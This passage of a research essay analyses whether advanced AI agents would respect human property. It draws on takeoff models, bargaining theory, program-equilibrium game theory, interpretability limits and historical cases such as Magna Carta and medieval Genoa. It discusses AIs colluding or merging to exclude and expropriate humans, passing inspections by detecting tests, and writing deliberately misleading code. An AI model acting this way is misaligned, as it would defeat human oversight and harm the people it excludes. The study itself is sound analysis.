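Developers already know much more about their own progress than outsiders do. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report.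 According to the public version, AI was speeding up research but not yet by a factor of two, while according to the private version, the factor plausibly exceeded two.

Even full access might not show how capable an AI system is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

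### One AI that outgrows all the others

In the extreme case, a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, so no coalition can hold it back. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such an AI does not need to preserve the existing economy, and that no other agents that matter could learn from its robberies. Precedent, boycotts and other agents' fear of being next would all stop deterring it at once.

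This could happen through a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. Assadi describes a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

A simple calculation shows how r also affects a lead. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their research speed is proportional to their software efficiency. One agent is four months ahead of another on the same path, and the follower needs twelve months for its first doubling of total research effort. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

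| r | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2.25 | 9 |

If r is 0.5, the follower gradually closes the gap, but if r is 2, the same four months turn a modest advantage into a ninefold one. The formula would make efficiency infinite after two years, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth, but by then the leader might already be dominant. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas copying or theft would shrink the lead.

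Assadi cites values of r between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors and below 1 for soybean yields, and thinks r for recent AI progress is about equally likely to have been above or below 1. But that progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. A rapid takeoff would leave no time to build many more chips, and the AI would have to produce its own data, which is possible for chess but not for geography. Assadi therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimates that AI had made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments and other kinds of labour.

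METR's findings have weakened this case. METR found an overall speed-up of about two times, probably mostly due to AI, which is far more than those earlier figures suggested. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and Lorica notes that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear or the laboratories could stop.

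Assadi's estimate now looks too low as a guide to whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. It is harder to say whether the speedup could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's supply was not fixed while METR was measuring. A takeoff also need not produce a single winner. If several companies' systems accelerated together, the result would depend on how large any company's lead was and how quickly the others could copy its advances.

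### What could slow or soften the shifts

In Powell's model, the rising agent can promise only to share future output. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it does not give up some of its future strength instead. In his model, two sides that can bargain over power never go to war, however large or rapid the coming shift. In the worked example, the one-period fall leads to an attack because the rising agent's chance of winning will reach 70%. If the rising agent limited itself to 61%, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.61 × 8) = 5.61 to the declining agent, just enough to prevent the attack. The rising agent would keep about 4.4, compared with 2.4 from a fight.

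States have made such bargains. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the United States, whose navy was growing fastest, scrapped ships it had already built or begun. Chadefaux also identifies conditions under which bargaining can fail. A state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against every other. Some capabilities come in large units, so a state may have to concede either too much or too little. Bargaining can also fail when the sides differ in patience, because a rising agent that cares little about the future won't make sacrifices now for a later peace.

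AI companies are discussing limits of this kind, mainly so that human oversight can keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An agent could therefore become much more powerful without crossing such a limit.

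In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition of capabilities activities that works even if companies relabel their work to avoid it. If better algorithms keep letting each chip do more, a fixed compute limit would slow changes in capability but not stop them.

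A common limit on capability could also narrow the gaps between agents, since those below it can keep growing while the leader waits. But this works only if every serious contender takes part. If four agents pause and a fifth does not, the fifth gains on the others because of the agreement, which was meant to prevent such shifts.

Shared access is a gentler remedy. If every agent can use the newest model, a breakthrough by one changes the balance much less. Westover and Sheffield argue against counting compute that serves outside users toward the limit, partly because outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do. But the owner can withdraw access in a crisis or keep its best model for itself, so access protects the others only if they hold their own copies or have time to find a replacement.

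Advance notice of new capabilities can reduce suspicion and give others time to catch up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. But notice of a large shift also lets rivals know when to attack. In the worked example, the declining agent fights because it knows the shift is coming. Notice is therefore safest when it comes with an offer of access or a limit on growth, both of which depend on whether AI agents can check and enforce their promises to one another.

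## What changes if AI agents can verify and bind one another

People usually rely on reputation or courts to make their promises believable, but AI agents might have better tools. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. Or they could merge, either directly or by building one successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

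### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a simple version of mutual inspection. Each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player would do better by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The table gives a player's own payoff.

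| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Without readable programs, both players defect and get 0. Now suppose both submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. They cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the players never interact again.

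CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. Two CliqueBots that would have cooperated will defect if one programmer renames a variable. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues liken a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". AI agents from different developers would almost never have identical code.

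### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would predict what the other will do. It could run the other's code, but if the other program did the same, neither would ever finish. Barasz and colleagues analyse a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it.

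When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The system of proof can establish this from the two programs' code: if P is provable, P is true.
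3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, P is true" can also prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. But each needs the other's real code, a sound proof system and enough computing power to find a proof that the other will cooperate.

Simulation can also work if the program has a way to stop. For example, it can cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. If ε is 0.1, two such programs finish after ten steps on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this kind of program also cooperates with FairBots. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why the simple version fails with three players.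 Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.8 if ε is 0.1, so the work multiplies. This seriously limits its use for law, which usually involves at least a rule-breaker, a victim and someone who comes to the victim's aid.

Agents' ability to read one another's code also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. In the game above, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Three such agents might also have to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Barasz and colleagues list how the agents would divide it as an open problem.

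### How much the agents need to see

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs that had only partial information about each other. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it was programmed to cooperate with. They measured transparency from 0, where a program had no information about its opponent, to 1, where it could identify the opponent exactly. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed transparency of 0.14 or less, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures come from eight small programs and would differ for others, but they suggest that even imperfect inspection can be useful.

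Inspection is useless, however, if agents can change what they do without changing what others observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the possible outcomes are then the same as in the original game. Suppose an AI agent lets a rival test it in a thousand simulated crises. If the agent can tell a simulation from a real crisis, it can pass every test and still break its promise in a real crisis.

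### What binding promises add to the law

The rule of law would be much easier to sustain if agents could reliably inspect one another. In Weingast's game, only repetition gives a bribed group a selfish reason to defend the other group. Suppose instead that the ruler reads both groups' programs before moving, and that groups A and B each submit this one: "Resist every robbery, whoever the victim is, if the other group's program does the same. Otherwise never resist."

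Any robbery would now leave the ruler with 0, so it robs nobody and gets 6, while A and B get 8 each. If B switches to a program that accepts bribes, A's program will no longer resist. The ruler then doesn't need to bribe B, so it robs both groups and gets 12, leaving B with 2. B therefore keeps the original program, and the law holds in a single round, however impatient the groups are.

Binding promises would also remove the commitment problem that makes fast power shifts dangerous. In the earlier example of a one-period shift, the rising agent could prevent an attack by binding itself to hand over 57% of output in every period, which is worth slightly more to the declining agent than fighting. Agents could also bind themselves to limits on growth. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that AI agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without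 adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same.

Humans could benefit greatly from such promises if they got them early. If humans were the declining side in the example above, AI agents would have the same reason to promise them 57% of output. A binding promise would still hold when humans were too weak to win even 1% by force. It would give Hanson's retirees a lasting income they could not otherwise secure.

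### How the same promises can harm outsiders

In earlier models, some of the protection came from agents being unable to make binding promises. Agents of strength 3, 4 and 5 stay together because the weakest fears that if it helped the middle one expel the strongest, the middle one would then expel it. If the middle agent can bind itself not to do that, the two weaker agents both gain by expelling the strongest. The strongest could have offered either of them a similar deal, so each agent has a reason to make a binding agreement before the other two make one with each other.

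Binding threats are dangerous too. An agent that bound itself to attack unless others paid it could profit from a threat that nobody would otherwise believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore calls credible commitment "dual-use" and warns that it can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can prevent recourse when the stakes are high.

Inspection would also weaken the protection that humans get from precedent. In the earlier example with ten kinds of AI agents, a 1% yearly risk of ruin kept humans safe as long as they held no more than about 16% of all property. If inspection exposed nine in ten later plots in time to stop them, the risk would fall to 0.1%, and humans would be safe only if they held no more than about 2%.

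Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that humans could not join the deals by which AIs would protect one another's property. They say that if an AI proposed that both sides oversee the construction of a new AI, humans could neither design a trustworthy mind themselves nor tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. They allow that some minds might be able to reject every swindler, but think humans are extremely unlikely to be among them.

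Program games contain a similar danger. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a cold virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, yet nobody repays it for not doing so by infecting their friends. They add that people might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, and that caring about viruses would change the payoffs. Humans who could not read AI agents' code could not make their own cooperation depend on it, so an agent that reasoned like PrudentBot might see no more reason to cooperate with them than people see to cooperate with a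 cold virus.

Merging could exclude outsiders even more completely. If the agents with strengths of 3 and 4 merge, their successor has a strength of 7 against the outsider's 5 and needs no promises from anyone. If all powerful agents merge, no separate agents remain to enforce a law against one another. Human property would then be safe only if the successor had the goal of respecting it, or if humans were still useful to the successor or able to harm it.

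### Why verification may fall short

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi replies that AIs could not make perfectly credible commitments by sharing source code. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than formally verifiable software. A party that helps build a treaty bot could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. Private information can also make bargaining fail, because an agent may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving up an advantage. For instance, if it gave a rival a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, the rival could search them for weaknesses.

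Assadi doubts that sharing weights gives AIs a clear advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. This seems too sceptical, because an inspector with a copy of a model can run it millions of times and record every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. But the inspector also has to know that the copy it examined matches the model in use. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that code-based commitments run into difficulty when others can't fully inspect the code or when its owner can modify it after the inspection.

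Current research supports Assadi on opacity. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical aims, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

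One newer method translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). If the description omits too much, the reconstruction gets worse. The method can reveal things a model did not write, such as signs that it recognises a test. But the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network that researchers examine, as Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

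These tools can therefore provide evidence about a model's intentions, but they can't certify that it will keep a promise. Dubach also warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage them to satisfy the reader. An AI agent that redesigned itself to look trustworthy to inspectors could have the same problem, even if it was sincere.

More capable AI agents may become much better at inspecting one another, but this ability will probably vary among them. A weaker agent that could not detect a back door in a treaty bot would have the same reason as humans to distrust the bot. Some AI agents may therefore be unable to join such treaties safely, which would make them potential allies for humans.

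### Language models with readable strategies

Agents whose weights are too hard to read could still submit a short program or text to act for them. To test how well language models understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

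Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs for repeated games, revising them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, populations of deceptive agents and populations of cooperative agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both types. Readable code evidently doesn't guarantee that honest agents will win. Today's models are much more capable, which should make them better at both reading code and writing misleading code.

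Strategies in plain English have similar effects. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player reads another's written strategy, then decides whether to split 60 units with them or keep all 60. A language model applied nine strategies to one another. The strategy of always sharing came eighth, ahead only of always taking, and four of the nine strategies took from it. One of these four, Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters. This is an example of a stable order among cooperators that exploits those who share unconditionally.

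Another strategy, Chivalry, protects players who always share. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. With Glass's payoffs, a player loses about five times as much when one Chivalry player refuses to share with it as it gains by taking from one generous player. Taking from ten generous players is therefore profitable if there is one Chivalry player, but not if there are two. If a few powerful AI agents treated other agents according to how those agents treated humans, they might make exploiting humans unprofitable, provided that the other agents needed their cooperation. Glass's tournament shows that this norm can work, but not that AI agents would adopt it.

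*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that enforceable contracts helped the weaker player in a board game. Pairs of identical models played the game and could pay for each other's moves. Without enforcement, they broke 32% of their promises to pay. On some boards, the stronger player could reach its goal alone and the weaker one needed help. When software enforced agreements about who would pay for which squares, the weaker player's average reward rose by 68%, and the stronger player's did not change significantly. But when the contracts divided points instead, only one player stood to receive anything from the other on 39% of these unequal boards. The weaker player was also as good a negotiator as the stronger one, whereas humans would be worse negotiators than superhuman AI agents.

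Without enforcement, a promise may not mean the same thing to both sides. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents planned privately, announced an action and then acted. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting differences in payoffs lasted through all ten rounds.

### Whether humans could take part through representatives

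Humans could ask a trusted AI to inspect contracts and treaty bots for them. This answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, but humans would then have to judge whether that AI was honest. Several such AIs could check one another. If each of five had an independent 20% chance of missing a back door, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they had learned the same blind spots in training, or colluded, five might catch no more back doors than one would.

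Humans may not have to judge any AI's mind if they can restrict its actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that does this. In its example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. When the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating, the Airlock blocks the booking.

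The family has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does, but it doesn't have to trust the agent or understand its reasoning. Checking a proof takes very little intelligence, even if finding it takes a great deal, so the party that checks can be much less capable than the party it restrains. This is the best available reply to the claim that humans could never join agreements among superhuman AIs.

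The contract works only if the agent has no other way to act on whatever the contract protects. A powerful AI agent with its own data centres could run a copy outside the Airlock, and a strong enough coalition could seize the machines that enforce the contract. The contract also has to be written correctly. A spending limit is easy to write, but a ban on expropriating humans would have to cover methods that humans had not thought of, including changes to the law.

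Representatives also can't give powerful AI agents a reason to include humans in their contracts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that better cooperation between agents may come at the expense of those left out, such as humans who are less able to use the technology. Humans would have the most bargaining power while they still controlled the chips and power supplies that AI agents need, but it may not yet be possible at that point to build a contract strong enough to outlast that control.

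## Historical cases of limits on the powerful that held or failed

Kings, nobles and clans could not inspect one another's minds or make unbreakable promises. Some still lived for generations under rules that limited the strong, while other attempts at such rules collapsed within months. People with no force of their own did fairly well under some of these arrangements and very badly under others.

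### Magna Carta

In 1215 England's barons rebelled against King John, who had taxed them heavily to pay for two failed wars with France and seized property to raise more money. They took control of London and made John accept Magna Carta, a charter of 63 chapters that limited his power to tax, fine, imprison and confiscate. Within three months the two sides were at war again. After John died in 1216, the government of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, issued a revised charter, then changed it slightly in 1217. In 1225 Henry issued the final version, which lasted.

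Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, explain the difference by three conditions that a constitution must meet to be self-enforcing:

1. Its limits are public, and clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach.
2. Both the ruler and those who make the agreement with him gain from it.
3. It serves every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

The charter of 1215 met only the third. It ordered John to return whatever he had seized "unjustly" but did not define the word. The rebels would choose a court of twenty-five barons to decide what counted as unjust, and the court could seize the king's property if he disobeyed. The barons wrote this clause to guarantee enforcement, but it would have left John a king in little more than name, which was his best reason for choosing to risk another war.

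Henry's versions left out the court of twenty-five and the order to return property. A separate charter set out the law of the royal forests, another old source of conflict. Officials had orders to read the texts aloud in the county courts. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his lands in France. The barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued the charter, so both sides now had something to gain from keeping it.

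Leeson and Suarez knew the outcome before they applied their conditions, and much else had changed by 1225, including the king. They do answer one rival explanation, that the charter survived because Henry's guardian, William Marshal, was a noble himself, by pointing out that Marshal's versions dropped the clauses that favoured nobles most. But even the final charter was arguably not self-enforcing, since barons took up arms against Henry again and captured him in 1264. The charter seems to have given the king's opponents an agreed standard for judging him, without ending their conflicts with him.

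Magna Carta protected others besides the barons. The clergy, knights, towns and all free men received rights, and one chapter limited the fines the king could impose on villeins, who were peasants bound to a lord. The historian J. C. Holt thought politics rather than generosity explained these concessions, because the barons would need allies if they had to rebel again. Leeson and Suarez follow him on this point.

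England's Jewish community was small, and no rebellion needed its support. In 1201 King John had confirmed a charter, separate from Magna Carta, that let Jews own property and live anywhere in the kingdom, but Edward I expelled them all in 1290. The barons had asked him to, and in return they consented to a new tax. Magna Carta had given them this power over taxation, and they used it against a weaker party.

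Jews had been a source of money for the Crown. According to North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, Edward confiscated their wealth once Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. Edward and his next two successors then defaulted on their debts to Italians, as Hodgson (2016) notes in *1688 and all that*. The robbery spread, as the argument from precedent predicts, but to other foreigners, and very few English property owners suffered from any of these acts.

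### England after 1688

Four centuries after Magna Carta, English kings still broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He refused to repay the loan when it came due, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. The early Stuart kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them and used a royal court, the Star Chamber, to get around the ordinary courts. A king who might want another loan had some reason to treat his lenders better, but North and Weingast point out that rulers at war often feared for their survival and then cared little about future credit.

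Parliament's supporters defeated and executed Charles I in the 1640s, but the monarchy returned in 1660 and the conflict resumed. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns that elected members of Parliament. These towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the opposition party, the Whigs. This suited the king's supporters until James II turned on them too, and in 1688 they joined the Whigs in removing him. It is a clear example of people who benefited from a ruler's power changing sides when he used it against them.

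The new king, William III, could not raise new taxes, change the terms of loans or make laws without Parliament's consent, and he could no longer dismiss judges for rulings he disliked. North and Weingast give two reasons why this arrangement was self-enforcing. Parliament's supporters had already removed two kings, so their threat to remove a third was believable. They also agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government, which let William fight a major war against France and removed the Crown's main motive for seizing property.

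Parliament might have begun seizing wealth as the king had, since its members were no more high-minded than he was. But only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts could check both. An earlier Parliament had also destroyed the royal administration that used to enforce such seizures, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. Lenders responded quickly, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

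Historians dispute how much security the settlement added. Hodgson, who reviews their objections, argues that the property of the wealthy had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century and that the settlement changed few laws. Hoppit argues that property was at greater risk once Parliament met more often, because it could pass more laws. Murphy does not think the government's financial promises became more credible. Pincus and Robinson agree that political behaviour changed radically after 1688 but reject North and Weingast's explanation. Hodgson himself thinks the revolution drew England into a series of expensive wars, which drove the growth of taxation, banking and public debt.

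These are serious objections to the claim that 1688 made property in general much safer. They are weaker against the narrower claim that the king could no longer govern without the consent of people who could withhold money from him. Hodgson accepts that Parliament gained important new controls over royal revenue. And the rise in borrowing was better evidence about promises to lenders than about the security of other people's property.

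Parliament represented wealth holders, and it was much less careful with the rights of others. At the start of the eighteenth century, villagers shared the use of roughly a quarter of England's arable land. Parliament later passed thousands of acts that ended these rights. People with a recognised legal claim usually received something in exchange, but many poor villagers who had used the land by custom lost it legally and got little or nothing. Secure property rights also covered the ownership of slaves, which British law protected until Parliament abolished it in 1833.

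### Genoa's hired peacekeeper

Medieval Genoa is a closer parallel to a world of AI agents because it began without a ruler. Greif's *Building a State* explains its history through the relations between two armed clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos. Shortly after 1096, the city's residents formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. The clans made money from joint piracy, and later from trading privileges such as lower customs duties. Foreign rulers granted these privileges to cities whose fleets they wanted on their side, or at least not against them. At home, each clan left the other alone because it expected to lose more than it would gain by attacking. The clans respected each other's property but robbed outsiders together, and stopped when the outsiders offered them something better.

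Prosperity made this peace harder to keep, as a simplified example shows. Let V be the value today of Genoa's future trade, which two clans share equally. Suppose a clan that attacks has a 60% chance of winning the whole city and loses 10 in the fighting whether or not it wins. Peace is worth 0.5V to that clan and an attack is worth 0.6V − 10, so it attacks once V is above 100. Clans that foresee this will avoid acquiring privileges that would raise V above 100.

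For a while, an outside enemy removed the clans' reason to attack each other. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with an army to reassert control over the cities of northern Italy. If there is a one in five chance that the emperor will take the city from whichever clan wins it, an attack is worth only 0.48V − 10, which is less than peace at any level of trade. The two clans shared the consulate that year for the first time in forty-nine years and won privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. By 1164, trade had reached a peak of fourteen times its 1155 level.

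In 1164 civil war in Germany kept the emperor away, but Genoa's trade was worth far more than before. If V had grown to 300, an attack was worth 170 and peace 150. That year the clans that had governed together went to war with each other, and they fought again from 1189 to 1194.

Genoa's clans ended their war by accepting a podestà, an outsider who governed the city as judge, administrator and military commander, usually for one year. An agent of the next emperor had proposed the idea, because the emperor wanted Genoa's fleet for an invasion of Sicily. Greif argues that the podestà kept the peace because he was weak. Suppose the clans have strengths of 11 and 10 and the podestà brings soldiers with a strength of 4. If either clan attacks, the other clan and the podestà are together stronger than the attacker. The podestà can't seize the city himself. He could help one clan defeat the other,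 but the winner would then be much stronger than he was and wouldn't need to pay him. He does better by keeping the peace and collecting the generous salary the city pays at the end of his term.

The Genoese took great care to keep the podestà, their hired governor, neutral. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, trade or socialise in the city. He moved from one clan's quarter to another until the city built him a house. After his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave for several years. Under this system Genoa defeated Pisa, and by 1314 its trade was more than forty-six times as large as in 1160.

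But the podestà had no reason to disarm the clans, because the city needed him only while they were dangerous and evenly matched. The clans kept fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and raising their children to take revenge. Some asked the pope for permission to build family churches because it was too dangerous to worship in public ones. In the example above, a clan whose strength grew from 11 to 15 could defeat the other clan and the podestà together. After 1339 the system could no longer keep the peace, and Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years.

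Some property became safer even during this violence. Genoa had borrowed heavily from families outside the main clans. After losing a war to Venice in 1381, it could not repay them, so it gave them control of various taxes. These creditors organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio. Machiavelli observed that anyone who won power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights because it had arms, money and influence. The creditors were powerful enough to protect their property without controlling the government.

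### How an order can strengthen or weaken itself

The podestà's system kept working for decades while the conditions it depended on got worse. Greif and Laitin, in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, call such conditions quasi-parameters. People treat them as fixed from day to day, although the institution slowly changes them. Examples are a city's wealth, how well armed its clans are, and whether people think of themselves as citizens or as clan members. An institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people will keep to its rules, and undermines itself if they narrow it. Behaviour may stay the same throughout, so a collapse can look sudden even when its causes have built up over generations.

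Greif and Laitin compare Genoa with Venice, where clans had also fought over the highest office, doge. From 1032 the Venetians used councils to limit the doge's power. To choose each new doge, they drew thirty members of the Great Council by lot, then held nine more rounds of lots and selection. No family could have two members on the same committee. All the important clans shared the profits of government whatever their strength, and each expected the rest to unite against any clan that tried to seize power. Clans therefore gained little by arming themselves, and loyalty to them slowly weakened.

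Two cities can't prove the theory, especially since Venice's clans were more equal from the start and the city had a series of able leaders. But the contrast is useful for judging a law among AI agents. If each agent's share of the gains depended on how much damage it could do, every agent would have reason to keep building up its forces under the law, as Genoa's clans did. A growing AI economy would also raise the value of seizing everything, and might do so in years rather than centuries.

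Order among the powerful clans lasted longer in Venice than in Genoa, but Venice was no kinder to those outside the nobility and was better at keeping them out of politics. Genoa's clans competed for followers and shared some of their gains with them, and all residents could take part in overseas trade. Over time, commoners became rich and organised enough to form a political faction. Venetian clans did not need to buy such support, and no such faction arose there.

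### Iceland and Athens

Medieval Iceland had laws but no executive, so no king, army or police carried out the courts' judgments. From about 930, free men met every summer at an assembly, the Althing, where a few dozen chieftains controlled lawmaking and the courts. Whoever won a case had to enforce the judgment with the help of relatives and a chieftain. If the loser defied the court, it could declare him an outlaw, and anyone could then kill him.

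Iceland's chieftain system gave weak free people more protection than one might expect. Farmers could choose which chieftain to follow, so chieftains competed for their support. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger, who then had a reason to enforce it. Iceland's early slaves had no such protection. Humans might similarly sell their claims against one powerful AI agent to another, provided that several agents of similar strength were willing to buy them.

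In medieval Iceland, chieftaincies could pass to a new holder by inheritance, gift or sale, and by the early thirteenth century a handful of families had acquired most of them. Acquiring another chieftaincy broke no law, so the other chieftains had no breach to punish. Farmers had fewer rival chieftains to turn to, and the families fought one another for decades. In 1262–64 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

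Classical Athens also left much of its law enforcement to private citizens. Any citizen could prosecute many kinds of offence on the community's behalf, and juries of several hundred men heard cases in public. Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue that these institutions created common knowledge of what counted as a wrong and gave people reasons to help punish it. Apart from two short oligarchic coups, the democracy lasted from 508 to 322 BC.

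Athenians owned large numbers of slaves throughout that time. According to the orators Demosthenes and Aeschines, the law against hubris, or deliberate outrage, covered acts against slaves too. But a slave could not bring a case, and a citizen who prosecuted on a slave's behalf usually had little to gain. By contrast, Athens gave foreign merchants access to special commercial courts in the fourth century BC, because it depended on the grain they shipped.

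### Law for elites first

North, Wallis and Weingast argue that the rule of law usually begins among elites. In their account, most states in history kept order by dividing privileges among powerful people who might otherwise have fought. A privilege that belonged to one lord could later become a right that every lord held. Some societies extended the same rights to everyone else only after this, when members of the elite found it in their own interest.

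England fits this pattern. Hodgson writes that property rights were relatively secure for a minority by the thirteenth century, but that legal rights for the majority were still insecure some five hundred years later, during the Industrial Revolution. Athens never extended its law to slaves on equal terms, so legal protection for a minority doesn't automatically spread to everyone else.

The pattern offers limited comfort to humans among AI agents, because humans already have rights and would be losing power. Many groups that gained rights in England were instead becoming more useful or more dangerous to the elite, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or voters. The nearest parallel among the cases above is the Crown's Jewish lenders, whose charter stopped protecting them once the king could find money elsewhere.

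### When unequal societies met

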